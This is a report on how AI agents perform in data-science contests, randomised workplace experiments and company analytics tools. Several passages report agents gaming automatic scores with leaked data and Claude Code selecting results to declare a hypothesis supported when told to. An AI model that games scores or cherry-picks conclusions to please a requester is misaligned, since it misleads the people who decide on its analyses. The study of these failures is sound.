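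DrivenData, a company that runs data-science contests, has tested how far an agent can get when its user knows no data science. It gave Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 24 hours on each of three past contests, and staff mostly typed "Continue" when an agent stopped. The table shows the better agent in each contest, based on results from Clark's *AI Agents in Data Science Competitions*. The last column gives the agent's improvement over DrivenData's simple starting solution as a share of the winning entry's improvement.

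| Contest | Better agent | Rank of the version it submitted | Rank of its best version | Gap closed by the version it submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify animals in wildlife photos | Codex | 20 of 573 | 11 | 62% |
| Predict who got a flu vaccine, from a table | Claude Code | 251 of 2,277 | 251 | 93% |
| Score recordings of children's reading exercises | Codex | 19 of 37 | 12 | 46% |

In two of the three contests, Codex had made a better version than the one it submitted. It chose the version with the best result on the training data. Some AgentDS competitors avoided this mistake by distrusting their validation scores. Claude Code did worse on the children's recordings, where its final version was less accurate than DrivenData's starting solution. In the wildlife contest, it planned to check its model on five different splits of the data but used only one.

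The agents also avoided training any model for more than about 15 minutes, though winning models often need days. When the staff pushed Codex to work on the children's recordings for nine days instead of one, its best version rose from 12th to 7th place. This suggests that AgentDS's ten-minute limit matters.

The first two contests were for practice and may have attracted weaker competition than the third, which offered prizes. The agents were also older than those in AgentDS. DrivenData earns money from running contests, so it has an interest in finding that contests still need people.

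People who direct AI agents have done well in live contests. NVIDIA says one of its data scientists guided three AI models to first place in a March 2026 Kaggle contest on predicting which customers would leave a telecoms company. The winning entry combined 150 models chosen from 850, which takes a lot of computing, and NVIDIA sells the chips for it. Andrey Lukyanenko's team finished 93rd out of more than 6,000 in a three-month contest on the geology of oil wells. Agents wrote essentially all of Lukyanenko's code, while Lukyanenko chose what to try next, according to *How AI agents helped me win a Kaggle silver medal*. Neither contest shows how well the people and agents would have done without each other.

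### Which problems agents win

Agents do best when the problem statement contains everything they need and a program can score each attempt. Programming contests are the clearest example. In 2026, an OpenAI model won a leading contest with 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*.

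On AgentDS, GPT-5.5 scored 0.933 on predicting shelf life and 0.800 on predicting which customers would use a coupon, although it wrote each program in one attempt. In both problems, the additional information was in structured text files that a program can read easily. Agents did worse on insurance pricing and product recommendations, which required information from images. Several human competitors used existing image-recognition models for this. The agents could have done the same but usually fell back on standard methods for tables.

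Automatic scoring can favor flawed models. For example, a model might use leaked information, such as a column that a company fills in only after the event being predicted. The model would score well in a contest but fail when the company used it, because the column would still be empty. SnipVote's *Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (2026), an AI-written summary of a research paper, reports that most agent solutions to 220 data-science tasks contained at least one methodological fault. Solutions with leaked information tended to score higher.

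Rank also exaggerates some differences. In the flu-vaccine contest, 250 people beat Claude Code, but it had closed 93% of the gap to the winner. A clinic deciding whom to send a reminder would hardly notice the remaining difference and have little reason to pay a data scientist for weeks of work to remove it. A large bank that loses millions to fraud might pay for a slightly better model. Agents are therefore more likely to replace data scientists where an adequate model is enough, and to assist them where small improvements are worth a lot.

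The contests leave out much of what analysts do before modelling starts. Clark points out that DrivenData and its partners had already chosen the problem, gathered the data, picked the measure of success and written the documentation. In a company, the data team often does that work.

### One dataset, many analysts

Many questions that analysts answer have no score, and experts given the same data can disagree. In a 2018 study, 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, and 20 found significant evidence of bias. Several research groups have now repeated such studies with AI agents.

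In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 AI agents ten years of trading records for a large American share fund and six questions about the market. They modelled the test on an earlier study in which 164 teams of finance researchers did about 27 years of work in total. The agents took about 25 hours and cost $1,558. They disagreed with each other much as the human teams had, though they tried a narrower range of methods.

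Most of the disagreement came from a few choices. When the agents estimated how fast trading volume had grown, the middle half of their answers covered a range of 10.7 percentage points a year, largely because some had counted shares and others dollars. Among agents that measured volume the same way, that range was at most a quarter of a point. If the share price doubles and people trade the same number of shares, dollar volume doubles and share volume stays the same. The homeware chain's director would face the same difficulty with "sales", which could mean units sold or revenue.

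Having other AI models review the reports hardly reduced the disagreement. The disagreement fell sharply when the agents saw the five top-rated reports, but mainly because they copied those reports. A manager who gets the same answer from several agents should therefore check whether they worked separately.

Agents also came close to human researchers on a question about immigration. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and Codex each test 20 times whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using data that 73 human teams had worked on in an earlier study. The agents' estimates were mostly similar to the human teams', and most estimates from both groups were consistent with an effect of zero.

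Alizadeh and colleagues also asked the agents to reproduce the numbers in the published paper. Given the original code, the agents matched them exactly. Without it, Claude Code matched fewer than 1% of the results exactly, although both agents usually got the direction and statistical significance right once they had a description of the statistical models. One reason for the mismatches was that the income column used 999,996 for people who hadn't answered, and neither the paper nor its supplement explained how the researchers had handled them. Analysts learn this kind of convention from colleagues, as with the website sales missing from `sales_daily`.

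Agents' conclusions also depend on their instructions. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran nearly 5,000 analyses of three datasets, including the football one, and varied the instructions. Agents told to look hard for supporting evidence supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the dataset, than agents told that it was implausible. A second AI rejected a third of the runs as invalid, but the conclusions of the remaining runs still varied with the instructions.

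In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) told some AI agents that immigration strengthens support for the welfare state and others that it weakens it. Each agent tried 100 models and reported one. The difference between the two groups' estimates was 72% of the difference between those of human researchers who favoured immigration and those who opposed it. The groups' results were almost the same at first but diverged as the agents chose what to try next. When an early result showed a negative effect, an agent told that immigration weakens support accepted it, while one told that it strengthens support attributed the result to differences between countries and adjusted for them. Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics checked 40 of the reports, and for 31 of them most reviewers found no major error.

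Alizadeh and colleagues found that a stated belief changed their agents' methods but not their overall estimates or conclusions. Their agents were newer, and each reported many models, which left less room to pick a convenient one. Bertran and colleagues also found that beliefs had much less effect than instructions to find support. Agents are probably easy to steer when they report only one result, which is what a busy manager usually asks for.

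An explicit request changed the conclusions of even the newer agents. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to select results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs that declared it supported rose from 10% to 90%, while the estimates hardly changed. The agent had left out the rule for deciding when the evidence was strong enough.

An analyst can also give a director the answer the director wants, and the human researchers in these studies were hardly neutral. But Miao and colleagues found that an agent can complete one analysis in about 15 minutes for about $1.68, so a director who dislikes an answer can get ten more the same morning. A data team can also run many analyses at that price and report how much the answer varies. If half of them count sales by order date and half by delivery date, somebody still has to know which date matters for the director's decision.

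## Randomised experiments with people who use AI for data analysis

Unlike AgentDS, a randomised experiment can separate the effect of AI from the skill of the people using it. Researchers randomly choose who may use AI, so any difference in skill between the groups is due to chance. They then give everyone the same task and compare the results.

The experiments on data analysis had quite different results. Management consultants with access to ChatGPT, most of whom could barely code, did almost as well as data scientists on some tasks. Staff at Ireland's central bank made about twice as many mistakes with AI as with a spreadsheet.

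### Consultants doing data scientists' work

In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues report an experiment at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm, in March and April 2024. They randomly assigned 986 consultants to two groups. One group got ChatGPT with GPT-4 and 15 to 20 minutes of training in using it for technical problems. The other got training in using Google and programming help sites such as Stack Overflow. Forty-four BCG data scientists did the same tasks without AI to set a benchmark.

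Each consultant did two of three tasks and had 90 minutes for each. In the coding task, they wrote Python code to clean and join two files of customer and order records, then find the five customers with the highest average cost. In the statistics task, they looked for mistakes in an AI-written plan for predicting which couples would take out a mortgage, and interpreted charts of a model's errors. In the prediction task, they used the results of past international football matches to work out how predictable each match had been. The designers, from BCG and OpenAI, made sure that ChatGPT got the answers wrong if a consultant only gave it the task.

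The table shows how many percentage points each group scored below the data scientists' average. The last two columns cover only consultants who said beforehand that they were comfortable with coding.

| Task | All, without ChatGPT | All, with ChatGPT | Coders, without ChatGPT | Coders, with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 | 14 | 56 | 5 |
| Statistics | 32 | 12 | 21 | 5 |
| Prediction | 43 | 26 | 47 | 20 |

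ChatGPT raised the average score by 49 points on coding, 20 on statistics and 18 on prediction (the table's averages are rounded). On coding, the difference between consultants with ChatGPT and data scientists was small enough to be due to chance. But the score counted how many of ten steps a consultant got right, and only five consultants with ChatGPT, and none without it, got all ten.

The prediction gap is harder to interpret because several models could have been valid. Wiles and colleagues scored each consultant by the distance to the most similar data scientist's answer. A data scientist's own answer is at distance zero by this measure, while a consultant with a good but unusual model would lose points. The remaining 26-point gap may therefore overstate how much worse the consultants' answers were. The task was also the most open-ended of the three, since consultants had to decide what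 "predictable" meant before they could calculate it.

The coding result supports one possibility in Autor and Thompson's model, that AI lets people without technical training qualify for technical work. But the task left out much of what makes data cleaning difficult for analysts. The consultants had instructions for handling missing, junk and duplicate records, and didn't have to discover an unrecorded problem, such as the website sales missing from `sales_daily`.

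Only 487 of the experiment's 986 consultants finished both tasks, 260 with ChatGPT and 227 without, though the main results remained significant when the researchers allowed for uneven dropout. They didn't test whole projects or advanced methods such as deep learning. One researcher worked for OpenAI, and most of the others worked for BCG, which sells advice on adopting AI.

The benchmark is also out of date. The experiment compared consultants using AI with data scientists working without it, and few data scientists would work that way now. Current agents could probably do most of the coding task alone. A repeat of the experiment might therefore show a smaller gap between consultants and data scientists on coding, but it would be less informative about what the consultants had contributed.

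Central Bank of Ireland researchers, whose own trial comes below, describe an earlier experiment in which BCG consultants with AI did significantly worse than those without it on a business problem that combined quantitative data with customer interviews. AI harmed results here but improved them in the coding task, perhaps because consultants solve such business problems for a living, whereas most participants in the coding task would have made no progress alone.

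### What people learned

Wiles and colleagues also tested whether the consultants had learned any data science. Afterwards, everyone answered five questions without ChatGPT, such as how to filter rows in Python and how likely a coin is to land heads three times in a row. The consultants who had used ChatGPT did no better than the others. The paper's title compares the tool to an exoskeleton, a wearable frame that makes a person stronger only while they wear it. Three hours is little time to learn, and the researchers expect longer practice might have a different effect.

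The consultants with ChatGPT also became worse at judging what it could do. Before and after the tasks, the researchers asked everyone how likely GPT-4 was to answer seven questions correctly. GPT-4 couldn't answer four of the questions in the later set, including one about which cities in a table had even-numbered populations. Those who had just used ChatGPT rated its chances on these four questions 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the others did. Newer models can surely answer such questions, but it is still concerning that an afternoon of successful use made people more confident in the model on questions it couldn't answer. A manager who has had several good answers from a data agent may be less likely to check the next one.

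*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* seems more encouraging about learning. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina, aged 25 to 45, for an online experiment in late 2025. Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or a home appliance shop. They had to reply with a diagnosis and a solution, based on a report with text, a table and a figure. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4.1 that already had the report.

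Afterwards, everybody answered questions about the problem without the assistant. Those who had used it did at least as well as those who had not. Among people with less education, those who had used it scored slightly higher, by 0.17 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary). People who had relied heavily on the assistant scored much higher if they had also put effort into the task themselves.

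In the BCG experiment, consultants answered general technical questions, while participants in the Argentine experiment explained a problem they had solved a few minutes earlier. Someone can remember why the café was losing money without being better at analysing the next business. Cruces and colleagues say that their questions weren't a general test of whether people had gained a skill. An analyst who uses an agent may therefore be able to defend a result in a meeting but still be unable to do the next analysis without the agent.

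### When people already have a good tool

*Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that the Central Bank of Ireland ran with 143 staff. The volunteers chose either a data task or a document task and did a short test without AI. The researchers then randomly gave some of them an application built on GPT-4o.

The 67 people on the data task answered six questions about an insurer's finances, which required 40 separate figures. People without AI had an Excel file with pivot tables, which let users regroup and total a large table by choosing from menus. They got 36.5 figures right on average. People with AI got 32.3 right, which is 12% fewer, and made more than twice as many mistakes (7.7 compared with 3.5). Both groups took about 33 minutes.

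Most people who were good with data had chosen the data task. In the preliminary test, 49 of the 67 got every answer right. They had a suitable spreadsheet and the skill to use it, so a chatbot could help them little and gave them several new ways to make mistakes.

One mistake was leaving out a word when typing a question into the application. Insurers must hold enough capital to survive large losses, an amount called the Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR). One question asked whether an insurer's SCR ratio had changed between 2021 and 2022, and some people left out "ratio". Another asked which funds the insurer could count towards the SCR, and people who left out "SCR" also got figures for a separate minimum requirement. Answers were better when people kept closer to the original wording. This kind of mistake is probably easier to notice with a pivot table, because the label is next to the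 number.

Other people wasted time by asking for too little at once. One question required an insurer's premiums for twelve lines of business, and some people asked the application about each line separately, although it could give all twelve in one reply. In a survey after the experiment, only 31% of the AI users who replied said they had copied the questions into the application as written.

Participants with more experience of generative AI scored higher on the data task, so some of the loss would probably disappear with practice. Newer models may also prompt users to clarify vague questions, but no model can recover a missing word if the question still makes sense without it.

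AI users did better on the document task, in which participants answered twelve questions about an insurer's published report and graders scored each answer from 0 to 4. People with AI averaged 2.21, compared with 1.89 for those without it, and took 33 minutes instead of 50. Some of the gain in quality came from how the researchers had written the questions. Two could be answered with "yes" or "no", which earned at most one point, and up to 35% of people without AI answered that way, while the chatbot usually wrote more.

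People with AI did better on a question about the board's responsibilities, which one part of the report covered, averaging 2.56 against 1.14 for people without it. They did worse on harder questions about the documents, such as describing the insurer's business model, which required information from all over the report. On that question, people with AI averaged 1.10 and people without it 1.93. Combining scattered facts is also a large part of analysts' work, as when the Duluth analyst compared sales records, a phone call and the marketing calendar.

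The experiment was small, and about a quarter of the volunteers dropped out. Participants timed themselves, and the application sometimes stopped working for up to three hours. Fitzpatrick and colleagues don't know how much the outages affected the results.

### Calculating the size of a clinical trial

PowerGPT, an AI tool for medical researchers, had a much larger benefit. Before a clinical trial, researchers have to calculate how many patients they need for a good chance of detecting a real effect. That chance is the trial's power. For a comparison of two group averages, with 80% power and the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of patients in each group is approximately:

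```
15.7 × (standard deviation / difference to detect)²
```

If a drug is expected to lower blood pressure by 5 points and patients' readings have a standard deviation of 10, the trial needs about 63 patients in each group. To detect a drop of 2.5 points, it needs about 250. Other kinds of data, such as how long patients survive, need different formulas, and using the wrong one gives the wrong sample size.

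Lu, Li and colleagues built PowerGPT and tested it with 36 people at two American universities (*Empowering Clinical Trial Design through AI*, 2025). PowerGPT uses a language model to collect details of a study from the user, choose a statistical test and send the numbers to established statistical software, which does the arithmetic. Half the participants used PowerGPT, and the other half used textbooks, statistical software and search engines, but no AI tools. Everyone had three hours for eight problems.

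| | With PowerGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sample sizes completed | 99.3% | 77.8% |
| Completed sample sizes that were correct | 94.1% | 55.4% |
| All sample sizes that were correct | 93% | 43% |
| Average time per problem | 4.0 minutes | 9.3 minutes |

The third row combines the first two by counting unfinished problems as wrong. People without AI had the most trouble with survival data. Only 9% of the sample sizes they completed for the log-rank test, a common test for such data, were correct.

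These problems suited the tool very well, because PowerGPT had a built-in function for each kind of test and three statisticians had agreed on a single correct answer to every problem. In practice, somebody first has to decide which difference would matter to patients, and in the example above that choice changes the size of the trial fourfold. The experiment also can't show whether PowerGPT is better than an ordinary chatbot, because the comparison group had neither.

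The contrast with the Irish data task shows how much the result depends on what people use instead of AI. The bank's staff got the right figure more than 90% of the time with pivot tables, while the medical researchers got the right sample size less than half the time with textbooks and search engines. A company deciding whether to give its analysts an agent would learn more by comparing it with their current dashboards and queries than from either experiment.

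### Checking other people's analyses

Catalini and colleagues expect checking to become the scarce step as agents produce more analysis. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI makes people better at checking in an experiment called the AI Replication Games, reported in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. In seven events during 2024, they randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team got a published social-science paper with its data and code, and had seven hours to reproduce selected results, find errors in the code and suggest further tests of the findings.

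Some teams worked without AI, and others could use ChatGPT however they liked. People in the AI-led teams weren't allowed to read the paper, the data or the code themselves, and had to upload everything to ChatGPT and follow its instructions.

| Average per team | Without AI | With ChatGPT's help | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Minutes needed, if successful | 82 | 93 | 180 |
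| Major errors found | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Suggested two good further tests | 88% | 86% | 63% |

A major error was one that could change the paper's conclusions, such as a badly defined variable or two files joined incorrectly. The double-counted orders in the homeware example would be one. Teams with ChatGPT found fewer than half as many major errors as teams without AI. They found slightly more minor errors, but that difference could be due to chance.

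Brodeur and colleagues suggest that some teams may have relied too much on the tool or handed it part of the responsibility. The gap also depended on the software. Teams without AI that worked in Stata, a statistics program popular with economists, found significantly more major errors than every other group. With only 103 teams, it is hard to tell whether ChatGPT distracted people from the errors or a few very good Stata teams raised the average for teams without AI.

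People weren't especially good at finding errors either. On average, the teams missed about 85% of the errors the organisers already knew about, although many participants were professors and postdoctoral researchers. A company that has an analyst review an agent's code for an hour shouldn't assume that the analyst will find its errors.

The results for the AI-led teams are out of date. ChatGPT ran Python, while the papers' code was mostly in other languages, and participants had to pass errors back and forth by hand. In interviews, they described invented file paths, long rounds of debugging and getting tired of writing prompts. Participants received co-author credit however well they did, so some may not have tried hard. Even so, a 37% success rate could be useful for a first pass, since reproducing a paper for a leading economics journal costs about $365 on average.

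*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, June 2026) includes a newer, small trial that used an agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, instead of a chatbot. Five people with master's degrees in data science tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers in machine learning and social science. Each person was randomly assigned some papers to do with the agent and others to do by hand. Every paper was attempted at least once each way, for a total of 50 sessions of up to three hours each.

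Sessions by hand took 2.11 times as long as sessions with the agent. The true difference is probably larger, because five of the 25 sessions by hand reached the time limit and none of those with the agent did. In 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent, it did all the work after a person had started it. In the other six, people clarified the task, made suggestions or corrected the agent. Once, the agent wasted a lot of time on the wrong approach before it stopped to ask, as its instructions required.

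The agent was most useful for setting up the software each paper needed and getting old code to run. It at least partly solved 112 of the 114 problems it ran into, while people working by hand left 11 of their 60 unsolved. This may explain why AI saved time here but not in the Replication Games. The organisers of the games had chosen results they could reproduce with very small changes, such as correcting a file path, so ChatGPT had little to speed up.

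If session time is a good measure of an analyst's working time, the agent reduced that time to 47% of what it was. By the formula for analyst hours, a team that used to work 100 hours would then work 69 hours if demand elasticity is 0.5 and 145 hours if it is 1.5. The agent probably saved more time than this, because a person whose agent needs no help can do something else during the session.

Nadgir and colleagues didn't check whether the reproduced results were correct or look for errors in the original analyses, a task on which ChatGPT users had fallen behind in 2024. An agent that runs a faulty query correctly will still reproduce its error. The five participants had all co-written the paper and knew when they were using AI.

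The agent's confidence does not show which results need checking. In a related test with 39 tasks, Codex agents succeeded in 93% of attempts but estimated their chance of success at 32% on average. Their estimates were no better than random guessing at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones.

Redoing an analysis from its published description takes more judgement than rerunning the original code. In *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026), an AI system and a human team each did this for a 1996 paper. The team spent about 45 hours and got slightly more accurate figures for some demographic variables, while the AI came closer to the paper's main finding. The team reported that the paper didn't fully explain how it had measured racism, so they were tempted to try definitions until the numbers matched. This was one paper and not a randomised experiment, but it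 suggests that human replications can also depend on guesses.

### Novices, practitioners and experts

People who couldn't do a task alone gained the most from AI. In the Argentine experiment, participants who had completed at least half of a degree scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than those who had not when both worked without AI. With AI, both groups scored higher and the gap was 0.14. Cruces and colleagues designed the task to require no knowledge of the industry or the company, which removed one advantage that an experienced analyst would have had.

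The pattern was less regular among BCG's consultants. On statistics, those who could already code gained 16 points from ChatGPT, compared with an average of 20. On coding, they gained about the same as everyone else. On prediction, an open-ended task, they gained 27 points, compared with an average of 18, so people needed some skill of their own to get the most out of the tool there.

Results from other kinds of work are also mixed. In a study of 5,172 customer-support agents that Cruces and colleagues cite, novices and less skilled workers resolved 30–34% more problems an hour with AI, while the most experienced hardly improved. Among Kenyan entrepreneurs with an AI business adviser, the stronger ones gained and the weaker ones lost. In a review, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues conclude that novices tend to gain more on simple tasks but that the evidence on complex tasks is divided. They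 call a task complex if it scores high on at least three of four measures: how much knowledge it requires, how unclear its goal is, how much its parts depend on each other, and how much context it needs. More than 70% of the experiments they reviewed used simple tasks.

By that standard, most tasks in these experiments were simpler than the sales director's question about the northern region, because the researchers had already stated the goal and collected the data. The experiments therefore probably exaggerate how far AI closes the gap between a manager and an analyst on questions that depend on knowing the company. They may understate what AI now does for experienced analysts, since most of the experiments used chatbots from 2024 or 2025, and current agents can take over an entire run of queries and code.

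AI mostly saved practitioners time. Statisticians without PowerGPT completed nearly all of their sample-size calculations but took 8.0 minutes per problem, compared with 2.9 minutes for those who had it. Codex also saved time for the data-science graduates in the 2026 trial. The Irish staff using pivot tables and the researchers looking for serious errors had the least to gain, because they could do the work well with the tools they already had.

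In PowerGPT's trial, non-statisticians using the tool got 94.6% of their completed sample sizes right and statisticians using it got 93.7%, so training no longer made a difference to accuracy. The non-statisticians were still slower, taking 5.6 minutes per problem compared with 2.9 for the statisticians. On working time alone, a statistician would be cheaper unless they earned almost twice as much an hour. But a doctor who asks a statistician also has to explain the study and wait for a reply, which could easily take longer than the 2.7 minutes saved.

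## Company reports and surveys of data teams

Several technology companies have built data agents for their own staff and published accounts of them. These agents have to handle difficulties that the experiments left out, such as thousands of similar tables, changing definitions and vague questions from colleagues. The best published results come from Anthropic (2026), which said in June that Claude handles 95% of the company's business analytics queries with about 95% accuracy. This lets its data scientists concentrate on forecasting, machine learning and causal analysis.

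A year earlier, LinkedIn reported a much lower figure for a chatbot that writes queries for its product managers, engineers and operations staff (Chen, Bundele and colleagues, 2025, *Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics*). Expert reviewers judged 53% of the chatbot's answers to a set of test questions correct or close to correct. It used GPT-4o, an older model, but the gap between the two figures doesn't measure progress because each company wrote its own test for its own data.

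### Finding the right table

OpenAI had 70,000 datasets in January 2026, when Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026) described its agent in *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent*. One employee complained of spending a lot of time working out how similar tables differed, such as whether they included people who use ChatGPT without logging in. The homeware analyst had the same problem with only two tables, `sales_daily` and `orders`.

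OpenAI's agent looks for tables whose descriptions resemble the question. The tables' owners write some of the descriptions, and OpenAI's Codex writes others after reading the programs that build each table. Two tables may have identical column names, while the code shows that one drops logged-out users. In the homeware company, the code behind `sales_daily` might show that the program still looks for website sales from the old supplier.

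The agent can also search the company's messages and documents. When someone asked why use of one ChatGPT feature had dipped in December, it replied that a logging fault had caused an undercount since November 13. The Duluth analyst had to make a phone call to tell missing records from a real fall. An agent can find the explanation by searching only if somebody has written about the fault.

Meta (2026) found that 88% of its data scientists' queries use only tables that the same person queried in the previous 90 days. Its agent therefore narrows its search by starting from each person's past queries and AI-written summaries of how that person uses each table. An employee can also ask the agent to use a colleague's history and answer as that colleague would.

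Meta takes the 88% as evidence that much data work is routine. The figure shows that analysts reuse the same tables, but they may be using them to answer new questions. For example, the analyst who investigated Duluth used the `orders` table, as on most days, but still had to work out what had happened.

LinkedIn has millions of tables, and Chen and colleagues sorted the frequently used ones into 200 overlapping groups, based on who had queried them over three months. For each question, the chatbot picks 20 candidate tables, mostly from the groups that the user's team relies on, and a model then keeps the best seven. The user's team matters for definitions too, because employees who work on notifications define "click-through rate" differently from those who work on search.

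Uber's agent, an older system, asks the user to confirm the tables it has chosen. Johnson, Busch and Khune (2024) explain in *QueryGPT* that they added this step after users noticed the agent choosing the wrong tables. This check helps people who know the tables, but a manager who has never seen the data warehouse will probably approve whatever the agent picks.

### Why companies write so much down

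Claude never got more than 21% of Anthropic's test questions right without written instructions, but it consistently gets more than 95% right with them. The instructions, which Anthropic calls skills, are folders of text listing where the agent should look and in what order. The agent must try the semantic layer first. If the layer defines the measure, the agent gets the same number that appears on the company's dashboards. If not, it uses about 30 reference files that describe the approved tables and the mistakes people make with them.

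*Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of text-to-SQL research, gives the technical reason for using a semantic layer. Writing a query directly against a large warehouse means choosing among an enormous number of combinations of tables and columns. The layer reduces the choice to a small set of agreed measures, some calculated in advance, so answers are faster and more often correct.

Anthropic let Claude search thousands of files of old queries, dashboards and notebooks, and checked that it consulted them before every answer. Claude's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. For about 80% of the questions it got wrong, the answer was somewhere in those files, but Claude couldn't match the question to the right earlier example.

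According to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent* (2026), OpenAI also found that searching all past queries didn't work, because most of them were one-off explorations. Results improved when the team ranked queries by trustworthiness, with those behind popular dashboards at the top. Data scientists had usually written these top-ranked queries, so the agent improved partly by copying analysts' earlier work.

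Anthropic also tried to have a model write the semantic layer from raw tables and past queries. The definitions looked plausible but repeated the ambiguities they were meant to remove, and answers were less accurate than with a smaller set of definitions that people had chosen. Past queries can't settle how a company should count something. If half the homeware chain's queries subtract refunds and half don't, a model can describe both versions, but somebody with authority has to pick one. At Anthropic, Claude now drafts the documentation and a person is responsible for each definition. Convictional, a software company, reports that it spent a year trying increasingly complex ways to get accurate answers from AI, and succeeded only when its data team wrote the definitions.

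These definitions go out of date quickly. Accuracy on Anthropic's tests fell from about 95% to about 65% in the month after launch because the instructions weren't updated when the tables changed. Anthropic then moved the instructions into the same repository as the code that builds the tables, and added a check that flags any change to a reporting table made without a change to the instructions. About 90% of changes to the company's data models now include a change to the instructions.

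All this creates new work for data teams, such as deleting near-duplicate tables, deciding what counts as an active user, writing down known traps and collecting test questions. Agents do some of it. At Anthropic, an agent checks staff channels every few hours for complaints such as "that's the wrong table", drafts a one-line correction and sends it to the person responsible for that subject. GitHub's *How we built an internal data analytics agent* describes spreading the work beyond the data team. Product teams document the raw data their features produce, and business teams own the definitions for their reports.

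Writing instructions for an agent adds less work per question the more often people reuse them. By the time Meta opened its agent to wider testing, employees had written 4,500 "recipes", or instructions for a type of analysis, and had used them 150,000 times, about 33 times per recipe. If a recipe took four hours to write and test, that would be about seven minutes per use. A small company whose managers ask the same kind of question twice a year would spend two hours per use in the first year, and could just as well have an analyst answer it.

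The work takes longer at companies without agreed definitions. According to the newsletter Data Analysis Journal, Airbnb took almost three years to reset its definitions, and Uber took 18 months or more to get its new metrics system adopted. Current agents could speed up drafting definitions and rewriting old reports, but they would do less to help finance and sales departments agree sooner on what counts as revenue.

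### Checking the answers

The simplest check is whether a query will run. LinkedIn's chatbot has the database validate each query and goes through up to two rounds of repairs if the database finds a syntax error or a column that doesn't exist. This check can't catch mistakes that produce no error message, such as the double-counted orders in the homeware example.

Companies also test their agents on questions with known answers. At OpenAI, people write the correct query for each question, and a model compares the agent's query and result with theirs. At Anthropic, the person responsible for a subject can't offer the agent to colleagues until it passes a threshold, at first about 90%, on that subject's questions. Anthropic warns that such tests reveal gaps but don't show how accurate the agent is on the questions employees ask. Its 95% accuracy figure probably comes from these tests, so accuracy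 in daily use may be lower.

Meta lets teams write rules that a second AI applies to each answer. One rule is that weekly users should be below eight billion. The homeware company could expose the double counting with a rule that the number of orders never exceed the number of receipts.

In Anthropic's tests, adding a second agent to challenge every assumption behind an answer raised accuracy by 6%, but used 32% more tokens and took 72% longer. If accuracy rose from about 89% to 95%, wrong answers fell by roughly half, from 11 in a hundred to 5. An answer that used to take a minute would take about 1 minute 43 seconds, which matters little to a manager who used to wait days. Most of the gain was lost when a cheaper model did the reviewing.

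No company in this group has published how long people spend checking answers, which is the v in the formula for analyst hours. Their rules about who must check are the nearest substitute. At Anthropic, a person must approve anything sent to the company's leaders. All other answers carry a footer that shows whether the answer came from the semantic layer or a raw table, how fresh the data is and who owns it. Meta puts the query next to each number, which helps an analyst much more than a manager who can't read SQL.

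Even 95% accuracy leaves a lot to check. If a weekly report has ten figures and each is right 95% of the time, the chance that all ten are right is:

```
0.95^10 = 0.60
```

At 65% accuracy, the level Anthropic's agent had fallen to after a month, about 1% of reports would be free of errors. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but in AvalancheBench they tended to come in chains. At 95% accuracy, more than 60% of reports might therefore be free of errors, and the rest would have several each.

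Anthropic admits that it has no robust solution for answers that are wrong but plausible, which people use without objection. ZenML's *Agentic Transformation of Enterprise Data Analytics at Scale* (2026) summarises a talk in which a Meta engineering director said that wrong data, unlike wrong code, produces no error message and gets used in meetings to make decisions. Emma Tang, who heads the team behind OpenAI's agent, told VentureBeat that the agent's worst flaw is overconfidence, since it will settle on a table and start the analysis. OpenAI now instructs it to spend longer comparing tables first.

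### What happened to the data teams

The table shows what each company has published about use and accuracy.

| Agent | Reported use | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | 95% of business analytics queries | About 95% |
| OpenAI, 2026 | "Almost every team in the company" | No figure |
| Meta, 2026 | 77% of data scientists and data engineers each week, and about five times as many people in other jobs | No figure |
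| GitHub | Hundreds of users, thousands of queries | No figure |
| LinkedIn, 2025 | More than 300 people a week | 53% correct or close to correct |
| Uber, 2024 | About 300 people a day | About 50% overlap with the correct tables |

Some of the larger numbers should be read with caution. Tang's count of more than 4,000 of OpenAI's 5,000 employees covers everyone who uses any of the team's data tools. Meta's agents ran 30 times as many queries as six months earlier, but ZenML notes that an agent may run many queries to answer one question. Agent-built applications made up 67% of new dashboards at Meta within four months, and nobody outside the company knows whether they are as reliable as the old ones.

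Companies' estimates of time saved are also rough. Johnson and colleagues assume that a query takes about ten minutes to write by hand and three with Uber's agent. Uber's staff ran about 1.2 million queries a month, so if the agent wrote all of them, it would save 140,000 hours a month. But only a few teams had the agent, and operations staff, most of whom are not analysts, wrote more than a third of the queries. The estimate also leaves out the time people need to discover that a query is wrong. OpenAI's team puts its saving at two to four hours per query, but Tang thinks the greater benefit is that employees can do analyses they couldn't have done before. Those analyses save analysts time only if someone would otherwise have asked an analyst to do them.

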